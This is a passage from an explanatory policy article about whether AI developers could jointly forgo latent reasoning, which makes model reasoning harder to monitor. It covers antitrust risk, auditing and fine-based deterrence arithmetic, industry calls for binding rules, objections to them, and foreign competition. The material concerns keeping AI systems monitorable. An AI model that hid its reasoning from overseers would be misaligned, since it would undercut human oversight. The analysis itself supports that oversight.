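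### Antitrust and the law

Competition law could get in the way of a voluntary agreement among developers not to use latent reasoning. Companies that agree to avoid a technology that would make their products cheaper or better may look like a cartel. Amodei has acknowledged that an agreement to slow development could effectively breach antitrust law, and said the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve, and a shared ban on latent reasoning could invite the same accusation.

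The White House Accord may help, because its signatories are to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests this could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted, though that remains uncertain. Developers could reduce their legal risk if each published its own depth and monitorability results, without agreeing on what to build. They could also make similar promises separately, but a court might still ask whether they had coordinated.

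A law would largely avoid this difficulty, and it could also change the incentives directly. In the example with c at 1, a developer gains 1 by switching. If auditors would catch a secret switch with probability p and the fine were F, the expected fine would outweigh that gain once p × F exceeded 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 4, which equals all the business the switcher takes from its rival. With an 80% chance, a fine above 1.25 would be enough. A government that can't verify what companies are doing would need very large penalties to deter switching.

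Leaders of the major developers now say they want binding rules. Amodei has suggested giving the government power to block training runs or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have called for shared limits that would require companies to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki proposed mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. But by early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement.

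David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of many small custom models couldn't. This is a serious objection to requiring full audits of every model, but less so to a rule about latent reasoning that applies only near the frontier, as Redwood's disclosure proposal does. A developer could calculate the depth of a smaller model automatically, at little cost.

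An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that trains and releases its models at home. If such a developer published a highly capable latent-reasoning model with open weights, companies elsewhere would face pressure to match it, and their governments to relax the rules. Everyone could at least see that model's architecture. A closed model from a country without inspections would be harder to respond to, because competitors might not know whether its performance came from latent reasoning.
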